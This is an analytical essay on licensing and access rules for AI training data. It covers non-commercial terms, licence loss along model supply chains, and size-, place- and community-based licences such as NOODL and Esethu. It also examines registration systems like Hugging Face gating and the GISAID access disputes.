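**A non-profit with a paid interface.** An organisation with charitable aims trains a model and charges developers for each request, just enough to pay for the servers. Its charitable status doesn't decide whether the use is non-commercial. The Cologne court's view that cost recovery can be monetary compensation counts against the non-profit, and so does the American public's view of uses that earn money. Its best argument is that the fees are secondary to a research mission, though this is weak if it trained the model to launch the paid service and stronger if the charges came later. If the model holds no protected text, the non-profit can also argue that it is selling its own work and not the dataset.

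Many developers publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A firm can put these weights into a product without ever having seen the training data. If the weights contain protected parts of that data, the firm may need permission from the data's owners even if the model's licence is permissive, because a publisher cannot grant rights it does not have. If the weights contain no protected data, the firm only has to check the model's own licence.

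A model's own licence may also be non-commercial. The publisher of SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for instance, released the model under CC BY-NC. The restriction then comes from the model's publisher, whatever the training data's owners wanted.

### What happens to the terms in practice

A firm that downloads a model often doesn't know that the model's training data carried a restriction. Some of the earliest evidence comes from face recognition. In 2014 researchers from Yahoo and elsewhere built YFCC100M, a dataset of 100 million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr. Others later used 3 million of those photographs in MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition.

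*AI_COMMONS* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023) reports that the researcher Adam Harvey found the makers of such datasets misstating the licences, leaving out credits and ignoring limits on commercial use. It also says that the MegaFace case did not seem to breach the licences, so it is unclear how widespread the breaches were. It cites a 2022 study by Rajbahadur, Tuck and colleagues, which warned that well-known image datasets such as ImageNet might be unsuitable for commercial software because of the risk of licence violations.

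Withdrawing a dataset does not stop people from using copies they already have. The publishers of two face datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, took them down after complaints. According to press coverage summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, copies of withdrawn datasets stayed in circulation, and researchers went on to publish hundreds of papers based on them. The complaints were about ethics and privacy, but a copy made for commercial use would also survive a withdrawal.

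*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) was the first large audit of licences on AI training data. Its team worked with legal experts to trace popular datasets to their original sources and compare the licence each author had chosen with the one shown on the download platform. More than 70% of the datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face had no specified licence. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different category of use from the author's licence. The platform's version was often more permissive, so a user who followed it could still break the author's terms.

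A later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 applications. It found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application violated the model's licence. This figure compares each application with the licence on the model it uses, so it does not depend on whether models inherit licence terms from their data.

In July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from datasets to the models trained on them and the applications that use those models. They sorted the licences into categories and checked which categories remained at the end of the chain. Where all three links had a known licence, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category that imposed real obligations survived less than 7% of the time.

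One of these categories combines non-commercial licences with those that forbid altered versions, so the study gives no separate survival rate for non-commercial terms. For example, the licence for the image dataset wukong100m forbids both commercial use and altered versions. Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on it, none of which carried the restriction forward.

The study calls this "license laundering", a term that assumes a dataset's obligations ought to pass to the model. If a model is not an adaptation of its data, its publisher may be entitled to choose a permissive licence, and the missing restriction is not a breach. The study acknowledges that it tracks labels, not legal status. It could trace only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. The results are therefore good evidence that information about restrictions gets lost,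 but much weaker evidence of how often anyone breaks the law.

Carelessness probably explains much of the loss of non-commercial clauses. An earlier audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), examined permissive licences, which require little more than including the licence text and notices. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face fully complied, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Publishers who neglect even these simple requirements could also drop a non-commercial clause without any commercial motive.

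Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to add a contract or gated access. Harvard has done both.

### Who bears the uncertainty

The confusion that Creative Commons found among the public in 2009 also exists among professionals. The research that MLCommons funded combined interviews, an online survey and a literature review covering eight jurisdictions. It found that current data licences cause significant confusion because they don't define "non-commercial", and suggested that a clearer term would encourage more sharing. Nobody seems to know how many projects this confusion has stopped.

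Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance writes that the line between commercial and non-commercial use is "far less clean than it appears", and that barriers meant for corporations will fall hardest on smaller users. The four examples support the first claim. The second is plausible, since a large company can pay lawyers to assess the risk or defend a fair-use argument, while a small laboratory may pick another dataset. The German rule that doubts count against the licensor helps only users who can afford a court case.

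A steward can remove much of the doubt by writing its own contract that covers specific cases, such as training by a company for research, charging for an interface or selling the weights. It could not call this contract a Creative Commons licence. The steward could also replace the test of purpose with a size threshold, since a firm's turnover is easier to establish than its intentions.

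## Sorting users by size, place or community

Paul Keller's framework for Europeana treated commercial users as the ones who might have to pay. Four months later, in April 2026, he replied to two critics, Dave Hansen and Farzaneh Badii, in Open Future's *Beyond Control and Compensation*. He agreed with Hansen that users should not be sorted by whether they are commercial, and proposed sorting them by the size and capacity of their organisation instead. Other licences base their terms on who owns a business, where the user lives, or which community the data came from.

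### Size and capacity

Keller's revised framework has four principles:

1. Terms depend on an organisation's scale and capacity, not on whether it means to make money.
2. The steward publishes standard tiers and does not negotiate case by case.
3. Research institutions, civil-society organisations and open-source projects qualify automatically for free access, and need no lawyer to get it.
4. Large commercial users contribute to the cost of the bulk service, the digitisation behind it and its upkeep. The steward does not treat them as a source of profit.

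Ruling out negotiation is as big a change as dropping the distinction between commercial and non-commercial use, because the December framework allowed it and Harvard still requires companies to negotiate. Keller now thinks negotiation turns stewards into gatekeepers and shuts out anyone without a legal department.

Size matters to Keller because it bears on whether a user can afford to help maintain the infrastructure it depends on. But Keller gives no figure for "large", and the fourth principle still uses the word "commercial". A ten-person company that sells software is not a large commercial user, a research institution, a civil-society organisation or an open-source project. The first principle implies that it should pay little or nothing, but no tier clearly includes it.

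Some licences for AI models set exact thresholds. Meta's licence lets a company use its Llama models commercially for free unless the company and its affiliates had products with more than 700 million monthly users in total in the month before Meta released that version. A company above the threshold has to ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Stability AI, which makes image generators, sets a revenue threshold that affects much smaller companies. Under its community licence, an organisation with more than $1 million in annual revenue needs a paid licence for commercial use.

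Which firms exceed a threshold depends on what it measures and when. A trading firm with billions in revenue and no public users is below Meta's threshold but far above Stability AI's. Because Meta counts users only at the time of release, a start-up that later grows very large can keep using that version, whereas a revenue test can apply to a firm in the year it grows.

Suppose a start-up has 20 employees and no revenue, but a technology giant owns 30% of it and supplies its computing. The start-up is below both thresholds, since "affiliates" usually means companies under common control. Yet it can train on a whole library collection about as easily as the giant can, so by Keller's criterion of capacity it probably ought to pay. To identify such a company, a steward would have to ask about its shareholders, its computing deals and the investor's rights to the finished model. Companies often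 keep these details confidential, so a size test that included them would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

A large public hospital may have thousands of staff and a budget of a billion euros but no money to spare for data. A revenue test would still make it pay. Keller's third principle might exempt a teaching hospital as a research institution, but probably not a district hospital that only treats patients. The steward could exempt all public bodies, though it would then be sorting by kind of organisation as well as size. It could also charge only the companies the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. That would exempt every hospital, but it could also exempt a wealthy AI company.

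Badii objects that logins, contracts and institutional approval exclude people with few resources, such as Marwa, a hypothetical researcher building an AI application. Keller replies that the ordinary interface, with its rate limits, would serve Marwa well enough, and that anyone who really needs bulk data must already have the computing power and institutional backing to deal with conditions. This reply seems hasty. A scholar who wants every Greek text in a collection may need the whole file to find them, and can filter it on an ordinary computer, but may be unable to pay for the file and have no university's support. Keller's free tier would help this scholar only if it also admitted individuals.

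### Who owns the business

The Peer Production Licence sorts commercial users by who owns the business, regardless of its size. Dmytri Kleiner, a software developer, presented it in *The Telekommunist Manifesto* (2010) as an adaptation of the Creative Commons BY-NC-SA licence. Anyone may use the work non-commercially, but only worker-owned businesses that share all their gains among their workers may use it commercially. Other firms need a separate licence from the work's owner, who can charge for it.

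Kleiner called the idea "copyfarleft". Under ordinary copyleft, a company with capital can build a profitable business on work that volunteers shared, while the volunteers earn nothing. Kleiner wanted producers who hold their property in common to use the commons for free, and those who profit from other people's wage labour to pay for it.

A co-operative with thousands of members and a healthy surplus therefore pays nothing, while a café owner with one employee needs permission. A charity that sells training courses to fund its work also needs permission because it has no worker-owners, even though nobody takes a profit. The licence still depends on deciding what counts as commercial, the problem Keller wanted to avoid, because the ownership test applies only to commercial uses.

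*Legal frictions for the re-use of the open web for AI training* (Chandrasekhar, 2025) lists copyfarleft among the emerging alternatives for AI training data but names no dataset that uses it.

### Where the user lives

Licences that sort users by place are older than the dispute over AI. Creative Commons' *Developing Nations 2.0* licence granted its freedoms only in poorer countries, and Creative Commons withdrew it in 2007, partly for lack of demand. The idea has returned in licences for African language data, because the companies best able to build products from the recorded speech are usually based on a different continent from the people who record it.

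The best-known such licence is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), whose name comes from an Igbo phrase for raising a community. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Nairobi led the drafting and launched the licence in Senegal in September 2024. In *The NOODL license*, Omino traces it to a setback for Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Its members had been collecting African-language text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website until lawyers noticed that the site's copyright notice forbade text mining. Masakhane abandoned the data and turned to recording speakers. Recording is expensive, and many funders required the results to carry CC0, which lets any company use them without giving anything back.

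#### Why equal terms can be unfair

Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that identical terms produce unequal results when users have unequal resources. A start-up in Nairobi and a global technology company can download the same recordings. But the company has more computers, engineers and money, so it finishes a product first and sells it to the governments and schools that the start-up hoped to serve. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, adds that the company can combine the recordings with data that the start-up does not have.

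Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story in which researchers release data for 20 African languages under CC0. A technology giant uses the data to build a translation tool and sells it at a price the contributors' own schools cannot afford. The story draws on conversations with African developers but names no real product, so it illustrates a possible harm without showing how common it is.

The argument for NOODL also relies on a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that the law could not treat blind people like sighted readers by requiring them to get permission for accessible copies of books. The principle carries over well, but the court removed a barrier for the disadvantaged group, whereas NOODL adds one for the advantaged group. Making an American company pay does not by itself give anyone in Nairobi more computing resources, though it helps if the company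 provides something useful or if the delay lets a local firm get to market first.

#### The clauses

CIPIT, the centre that Omino heads, summarises the licence clause by clause in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. According to Tarkowski, a country counts as developing if the World Bank does not class it as high-income.

| Clause | Users in developing countries | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
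| Use and modification | Free and irrevocable while the user keeps to the terms | Only after paying or providing a benefit |
| Credit | Required | Required |
| Sharing adapted versions | Under the same or a compatible licence, after checking the location of any recipient in a richer country | Under the same conditions, with a payment or benefit as well |
| Breach | Permission ends, but returns if the user fixes the breach within 30 days | The same |
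| Change in a country's status | Five years to comply once the country stops counting as developing | Not applicable |

The dataset's provider decides what the benefit is. It might be money, access to computers, training, or a place for the original contributors on the team that builds the product. Tarkowski considers this part of the licence underdeveloped and thinks users need more examples of how it should work.

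The rule on selling is less clear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside Africa and the developing world, so that communities do not end up paying for products made from their own speech. CIPIT gives the same rule in its summary. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. Both readings could be right if the licence limits only where people may sell. In a talk, Omino described a simpler scheme in which African developers get the data under CC0, developers in countries such as Brazil get it under a Creative Commons licence, and multi-million-dollar companies negotiate.

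A Nairobi start-up would need to know whether it could sell a Dholuo dictation app in Kenya. CC0 would allow the sale, but the rule that Okorie and Omino describe would forbid it. Under that rule, the start-up could sell the app in Germany, where few people speak Dholuo, but not in Kenya, where most speakers live. The rule would protect the community from high prices, but it would also close the most obvious market to the local firms that NOODL was supposed to help.

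Under the World Bank classification, China is not a high-income country, so its largest AI companies owe no benefit, but a small Portuguese university owes one. Tarkowski sees no good reason to treat Chinese and American companies differently when the concern is concentrated power. A Kenyan doctoral student in Berlin would not qualify under CIPIT's definition of the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, but might qualify under Okorie and Omino's wording, which covers users "in or from" Africa.

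#### The first dataset

The first NOODL dataset, *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025), appeared in December 2025. It contains 51 hours of Dholuo read aloud by 59 people. Dholuo has up to five million speakers in Kenya and Tanzania. In April 2026 Tarkowski still described NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset.

The licence requires users in developed countries to provide a benefit before they start, but on the dataset's page they are only "encouraged" to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers. The page's suggestions include scholarships, translation software and support for local businesses, with no amounts. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from the page that payment is optional. The page also requires everyone to agree not to re-host or re-share the recordings, although the licence lets users in developing countries share them.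 Neither the page nor Tarkowski's report records any payment or other benefit so far.

DhoNam is on Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where stewards can share AI datasets while keeping ownership and control. Mozilla supported NOODL's development, helped fund the recordings and commissioned Tarkowski's report. Each steward chooses a licence and can add its own restrictions, which sometimes conflict with the licence. Digital Divide Data's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a set of recordings in another Kenyan language, carries CC BY, but the same page limits the data to research and forbids redistribution without written permission. People who filter the platform for open licences will therefore find this dataset even though it is not open.

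### African companies and everyone else

Lelapa AI, a South African company, disagreed with where NOODL divides users, because power is also unequal among developing countries. Lelapa's Esethu licence favours only Africa, so an Indian or Brazilian firm that owes nothing under NOODL has to pay under Esethu.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence and the first dataset released under it, ten hours of eight speakers reading news articles aloud in isiXhosa, a South African language. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African entities.

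A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. A large American company could set up a subsidiary in Johannesburg and try to qualify under the first test, which does not cover the parent company. A Nigerian start-up that registered in Delaware to attract American investors, as many do, fails the first test, and also the second if those investors hold the largest stake. A steward could avoid both results by checking who controls the company and where its staff work, but the investigation would take longer.

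Esethu is more specific than NOODL about how the money must be used. Extracts from the commercial agreement show that all proceeds must go towards recording more isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, other African languages. Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 within a year and pay for four full-time transcribers.

The paper's assumptions do not support its projection of 893 hours. It assumes monthly fees that start at 1% of the cost of the first dataset and grow by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, these fees add up to about 16% of the original cost, enough to buy 1.6 more hours of speech at the same cost per hour. Reaching 893 hours would require a far more favourable assumption, which the paper does not state. It also reports no actual licence income.

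The dataset's likely value to a buyer gives some idea of what a steward could charge. Meta had already published a speech recognition model that handles isiXhosa, and it got 35.6% of words wrong on the new recordings. Further training on them lowered the error rate to 31.0%. That improvement is useful, although Rajab and colleagues measured it on only 40 minutes of speech from two people. A foreign company that does not want to pay can keep using the slightly worse model, which limits the fee.

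Lelapa AI has described the arrangement in two ways. In its announcement *A Global First*, research lead Jenalea Rajab says that African entities can use the data commercially and that revenue from non-African companies pays for new recordings. Another version of the announcement quotes Rajab on "ethical commercial use" and revenue for future datasets, but does not mention where the companies come from. The licence may not have changed, but a firm outside Africa would learn less from the second version about how the terms apply to it.

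The Nigerian project NaijaVoices does not apply a geographical test. With 1,800 hours of speech, it is far larger than the Dholuo and isiXhosa datasets. According to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, research access is free, and commercial users sign agreements that direct support to the language communities. The paper gives no figure for that support.

### Guardianship of the Māori language

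Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, bases its licence terms on the community rather than the user. It makes speech recognition and pronunciation tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and releases them under Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Kukutai (2024) explains that the licences take their conditions on access, sharing and use from tribal protocols. The licence for the broadcaster's API forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech.

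These bans have a different rationale. Te Hiku Media writes that colonisation held back the ability of Māori to develop and innovate, and that opening its tools and data to everyone would allow a digital form of the same thing. The language is a treasure for which the community is responsible, so whether a use is acceptable must be settled before its price. A company cannot use the interface for surveillance even if it pays.

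The licence's ban on building collections might prohibit a Māori linguist from running old interviews through the interface to make a searchable archive, even though the archive would serve the language. Te Hiku Media could give permission, but the linguist would depend on its judgement.

The licence has users beyond its authors. With Te Hiku Media's permission, Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default for Māori cultural content from a New Zealand government laboratory. The evidence that it brings in income is much weaker. Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) lists $15 million in funding next to the licence among Te Hiku Media's achievements, but does not connect the two, and the money could as easily have been research grants.

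### Mixing datasets from different licences

Developers of speech and language tools for small languages rarely find enough data in one place, so they combine datasets. Share-alike clauses make that difficult when the licences differ. Anyone who adapts the isiXhosa recordings has to publish the result under CC BY-NC-SA, but adaptations of the Dholuo recordings have to use NOODL or a compatible licence. A merged and edited collection would have to meet both sets of terms, and the first forbids commercial use while the second requires users in rich countries to provide benefits. Although the two projects have almost the same aim, nobody can safely publish their data together in this form without extra permission.

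Okorie and Omino accept that a new licence adds to the confusion, and call for guidance and tools that show which licences are compatible. Chandrasekhar argues in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* that the variety of licences, though it causes problems of compatibility and enforcement, helps communities work out what they want in return for their data. Chandrasekhar also notes that AI2 first released its Dolma training set under its own licence, with restrictions that depended on risk, but switched to a more permissive one after developers complained.

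### Who decides for five million speakers

A language has no owner who can sign a contract. As Omino points out, copyright in a recording belongs to whoever made it, usually the research project rather than the speaker or the community. The community therefore has only as much say over how the recording is used as the project gives it.

In the Dholuo case, Maseno University held workshops with Dholuo speakers as part of a Mozilla pilot, and Tarkowski reports that the people involved in making the dataset chose NOODL themselves. But they were a small group in a funded project, and their decision covers a language that millions speak, some of them across the border in Tanzania. A Dholuo-speaking entrepreneur who would have preferred CC BY had no vote. The licence does not require consultation, though Tarkowski suggests making it a norm.

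Esethu gives speakers less of a formal role. Rajab and colleagues say that the eight readers received fair pay. However, the curators remain the stewards of the dataset, and the published extracts from the agreement mention no body that represents isiXhosa speakers. Te Hiku Media has a better claim to speak for its community because it is a Māori organisation and has worked on the language for over 30 years, though there are many other Māori tribes and organisations.

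Open licences aren't necessarily more democratic, since a funder that insists on CC0 also decides for the whole community, often from another continent. Okorie found that many people in the field were choosing open licences without fully understanding them. A mistaken restriction can be lifted later, but CC0 is permanent for every copy already released.

### Whether poorer developers lose access

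Sorting by place protects most developers in poor countries from fees, but not all poor developers. An unfunded volunteer in Athens has to offer a benefit for NOODL data, and a two-person company in São Paulo has to pay for commercial use of Esethu data. Combining place with size would solve this, because only large organisations in rich countries would owe a fee or benefit. The steward could also extend the obligation to large organisations everywhere, which would bring in the large Chinese companies that NOODL leaves out.

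The licences create some difficulties even for the users they favour. A developer in Ghana who improves a NOODL dataset has to check where a recipient lives before sending it to a richer country, which makes ordinary collaboration with a European university harder. An African volunteer group that has never registered a company may struggle to show that it qualifies for Esethu's waiver. The projects have not published how many people asked for the data, gave up or were refused, so nobody can yet compare these difficulties with the licences' intended benefits.

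## Registration and declared purpose

The simplest way for a steward to sort users by purpose, size or place is to ask them for this information before the download. Registration gives the steward a name and contact details. A declared purpose is the user's own statement of what they will do with the data. Many stewards ask for both on one form, although the two serve different aims and raise different objections.

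### From request to download

On Hugging Face, which hosts the Harvard books, any publisher can gate a dataset by switching on access requests. Visitors then have to log in and share some personal information. According to *Gated datasets*, part of the platform's documentation, approval is automatic by default, so anyone who supplies the information gets the data at once.

The publisher can add terms and questions to the form. The example form in BOINC AI's *Gated Datasets*, a copy of older Hugging Face documentation, asks the user to promise not to identify anyone in the data, has fields for their company and country, and includes a checkbox that reads "I agree to use this dataset for non-commercial use ONLY". The user declares their purpose only by ticking this box, which gives the publisher nothing to verify.

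A publisher who wants to review requests before granting access can switch to manual approval. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the publisher accepts or rejects each request for access to a group of gated datasets or models, and a rejected user cannot ask again. The publisher can also download an access report and withdraw anyone's access at any time, even if it was approved automatically.

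Programs can also download gated data. The program sends a personal token, a string of characters tied to the user's account, and the server either delivers the file or refuses the request, as *Access to gated repositories* explains on the platform's forum. Withdrawing access therefore blocks later downloads, including corrected versions of the data, but does not remove the user's existing copy.

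Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not to whole organisations. An engineer at a large company looks much like a student unless the form includes an employer field and both fill it in truthfully. Keller's plan to sort users by the size of their organisation would need at least that field.

### How GISAID gives and withdraws access

Virus researchers have used registration for much longer. The founders of GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, started it in response to H5N1 bird flu to get scientists and governments to share virus sequences sooner. *Data, disease and diplomacy* describes its terms of access. Users identify themselves and log in so that GISAID can monitor access. They agree to credit the laboratories that contributed the data, to make their best efforts to collaborate with them, and not to pass the data to outsiders.

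At this level, the user's purpose does not matter. According to *Interaction of Scientific Knowledge and Implementation of the Multilateral Environment Agreements*, GISAID's agreement does not restrict what registered users do with the data. A vaccine company therefore logs in on the same terms as a university. In Keller's vocabulary, this is controlled access because everyone gets the same terms.

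GISAID asks for a name for ordinary access and a declared purpose for bulk access. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it gave some users a regularly updated feed, mostly to run public dashboards that tracked new variants. These users signed a second agreement and promised to use the feed in a particular way. GISAID says in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) that it can end a feed if the user breaks that promise, while the user keeps an ordinary login.

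Contributors seem to like the arrangement. By March 2021 GISAID held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries, far more than any other database. Even its critics say that many countries send their sequences mainly to GISAID, which leaves geographical gaps in the fully open databases. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* points out that unrestricted databases serve public health only if the people who produce sequences are comfortable uploading them. But GISAID offers contributors credit and collaboration as well as a register of users, so its growth does not show which of these persuaded them.

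#### Disputes over who loses access

A dozen scientists complained about GISAID's management in Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021). They described an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions, and threatening legal letters to people who had broken the rule against resharing.

In March 2023 an international group published an analysis of sequences that Chinese scientists had collected at the Wuhan market linked to early Covid cases. GISAID suspended the group's credentials on 21 March. In its email to the researchers, GISAID (2023) cited complaints about their use of the data. The Hindu reported that GISAID publicly said the group had broken the terms and knew that the Chinese team's own paper was still under peer review. A spokesperson later told Science Chronicle (2025) that most of the authors had not answered GISAID's requests for feedback.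 GISAID lifted the suspension while its review continued.

The rule behind this dispute, to make "best efforts" to collaborate, is largely open to interpretation by whoever applies it. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it was hard to trust an organisation that acted in "secretive and punitive" ways.

The next large dispute arose when GISAID stopped updating the data file behind Nextstrain, a public website that shows how virus strains are related, on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher, who help run the site, report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID said too few people were downloading a data package made from the file, with 79 users and 88 downloads in seven months. They replied that the package was a by-product and that the website had received more than 36,000 visitors in the same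 period.

Both figures can be right, because five years after agreeing on the feed's purpose, the two sides interpret it differently. Bedford and Neher published emails from early 2020 to show that GISAID had provided the file for the website, months before the package existed. GISAID said that Bedford had never asked permission to use the data for anything beyond the package.

GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the results. Bedford and Neher declined because they change the software continually and want to keep their analyses separate from other people's. They asked for the same file GISAID gave to other websites. GISAID answered that nobody is entitled to such a file. It did not reply when Bedford and Neher asked how an outside website could apply for one.

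In its January 2026 account, GISAID described four people who had lost feeds. One had shared credentials with people who had never accepted the terms. Another had promised to show only summary data but ran a dashboard that let anyone anonymously download details of 17 million viruses. A third had let a dashboard go out of date while still using the feed, and lost an appeal to GISAID's own Compliance Board. The fourth, whose case matches Bedford's, lost the feed because of the low download figures. The first two cases, if GISAID describes them correctly, are clear breaches that any steward with a no-resharing condition would want to stop. The fourth depends on whether GISAID thinks a use is worth its effort.

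GISAID has published clearer rules for ordinary logins. Heavy automated traffic can trigger a 72-hour block, and GISAID suspends people who ignore its compliance team or whose credentials it links to data appearing elsewhere. When it terminates a feed agreement, it asks the user to delete the data and confirm the deletion, as GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) shows.

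Some of GISAID's critics still want registration. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* accuses GISAID of cutting off leading projects without justification, but also objects to the anonymous downloads that the fully open databases allow. It proposes "open, but traceable" access, granted automatically. GISAID would still know who had the data but could not choose which projects could use it.

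### What needs a purpose and what needs only a name

Most of the reasons for registration have nothing to do with why someone wants the data.

| Aim | What the steward needs | Declared purpose needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who uses the data | A name, and perhaps an employer | No |
| Recalling faulty or harmful data | A working address and a record of which version each person took | No |
| Forming a contract | An identifiable person who accepts the terms | Only if the terms differ by purpose |
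| Steering heavy users to a separate channel | An account or key, and a count of requests | No |
| Charging for or forbidding commercial use | A statement of purpose | Yes, unless the steward sorts by size instead |

Publishers have good reason to keep a register of who downloads a dataset, because it helps them recall the dataset. A register would have let the publishers of the two withdrawn face-recognition datasets write to everyone who downloaded the files from them, though not to people who got copies elsewhere. It would not have needed to record what each person was working on.

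An employee who clicks "accept" may have no authority to bind the company to a contract, so a data steward who wants the company to be bound needs a signature from someone authorized to act for it. GISAID says its agreements are with individuals, not institutions.

Governments are arguing about the same distinction between identifying users and recording their purposes. Under the Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO), countries that share dangerous viruses and their sequences are supposed to receive vaccines and other benefits in return. The annex that would set the terms is unfinished, and in November 2026 the WHO said that countries aimed to complete it by May 2027. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that without registration, nobody can tell who took the data, for what purpose, or whether they owe anything.

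A July summary of the talks, *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), calls registration "contentious". Some delegations consider it essential for accountability, while others see it as a barrier to research. The negotiators asked whether the requirements could differ by type of user, and how to stop users from avoiding their obligations by classing themselves as non-commercial. Users could avoid obligations in the same way by ticking a checkbox on a download form.

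Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes separating the obligations from access. Governments could impose them when a manufacturer seeks approval for a vaccine or sells it, because they have power over the company at those points. Love argues that conditions on the data give little leverage if the same virus is available elsewhere, and that they hinder scientific collaboration. This approach suits vaccines, which cannot reach patients without a regulator's approval, but a library that gives away books has no such checkpoint.

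### Whether sorting users means watching them

Hansen, writing for Authors Alliance, objects that a library cannot exclude companies without first finding out who they are, which "necessarily requires surveilling every user". He adds that guessing what people intend is unreliable and contrary to a library's values. Libraries lend books even to students with a record of poor citations, and leave misuse to the courts and to professional norms. If someone uses an oral-history recording to make a deepfake, for instance, the law on fraud and defamation already applies.

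Whichever channel carries the conditions, a steward who wants to charge some bulk users has to ask all of them for some information about themselves, including those who will pay nothing. Keller's move from purpose to size removes the need to judge intentions, but the steward still has to know where each user works. The steward could accept what users write on the form without checking it, which would require less monitoring but make the rule easier to evade.

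How much registration threatens free inquiry depends on what the steward records. A loan record shows that a reader wanted a book on abortion or bankruptcy, for example, while a log of bulk downloads shows only that someone took the whole collection. Asking users to declare a purpose makes the record sensitive again, because they have to explain what they hope to find. A library that cares about its readers' privacy therefore has good reason to ask for their names but not their purposes.

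Doing without registration does not always mean less monitoring. In July, the open sequence databases told WHO negotiators that they did not want to "police" their users, according to *WHO* (Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which favours registration. The databases proposed using AI to search patents, regulatory filings and publications for signs that somebody had used a sequence. Several developing countries found this more intrusive than a login, and the databases conceded that it would be difficult. If users are to owe anything, somebody has to identify them at some point. Hansen's preferred model, a paid channel beside a free one, avoids the problem because only paying customers have to identify themselves.

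Hansen also raises the constitutional concern that a state body may interfere with free speech when it decides who can have information based on who they are and what they plan to do with it. Many institutions with valuable collections are public universities. He cites no ruling on such a policy, and the concern does not apply to Harvard, which is private. The concern is more serious when an official reviews each statement of purpose than when a system admits everyone who meets published criteria, because an official can favour some opinions over others. GISAID is not a state body, and it gave procedural reasons for the 2023 suspensions. But the people it suspended were investigating a very politically sensitive scientific question, and they had no independent body to appeal to while suspended.

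### Marwa and the open layer

Farzaneh Badii's essay *No One Should Control The Internet After AI* concerns people who would be willing to give their names but cannot cope with the demands that follow. In Keller's summary for Open Future, Badii's imagined developer, Marwa, represents researchers in the Global South, independent developers and small organisations without lawyers. Badii would limit server load only by technical means, such as rate limits that apply to everyone regardless of identity or purpose. She accepts Wikimedia Enterprise because it added a service without closing off existing access.

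Marwa could register in a minute through an automatic gate like Hugging Face's. Manual approval by a steward who has never heard of her would be a bigger obstacle. So would a promise like the one Harvard requires, to cover its losses and legal fees after a breach, because a careful person would want legal advice before agreeing. Badii's criticism therefore applies more to demanding contracts than to registration itself.

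Keller answers that Marwa would stay on the open layer, which consists of single items and the ordinary interface. The conditions apply only to bulk exports and high-volume interfaces, which institutions are building at their own expense largely because AI developers want them. He thinks Badii has combined a developer with few resources and a large-scale data collector, and "these two profiles do not coexist in the same actor".

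That was more plausible when making a language model meant training one from scratch. Today many developers instead fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. One person with a rented graphics processor can do this. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and although that figure does not show who made them, fine-tuning is the obvious route for anyone without a data centre. The BADDO project at UC3M, a university in Madrid, plans to fine-tune a model on the religions of late antiquity.

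Fine-tuning does not always require bulk access. Suppose a library's interface delivers one book every ten seconds. If Marwa knows which 5,000 books she wants, she will have them in about 14 hours and, as Keller says, never encounter the conditions. If she has to search the full text of all 983,004 Harvard books, the same interface will need almost four months. Compiling the Corpus of Open Greek was that kind of task, which needs a whole collection but far less computing power than training a large model on it.

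The virus dashboards are real examples of small projects that need all the data. Nextstrain cannot show how strains are related from a handful of sequences. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reports that Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied for a GISAID feed to display mutations on the university's genome browser. These people had skills and respectable employers, so they are better off than Marwa. Yet Bedford's backing did not save Nextstrain's feed, because GISAID made the decision and there was no published rule for who qualified.

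Keller's claim that small actors never need bulk data is therefore wrong, though it probably holds for most people who want a limited set of texts. He partly allows for this by requiring a simple free tier open to people without institutional backing. But his rules would automatically admit Marwa if she published her code, and might not if she hoped to sell her app.

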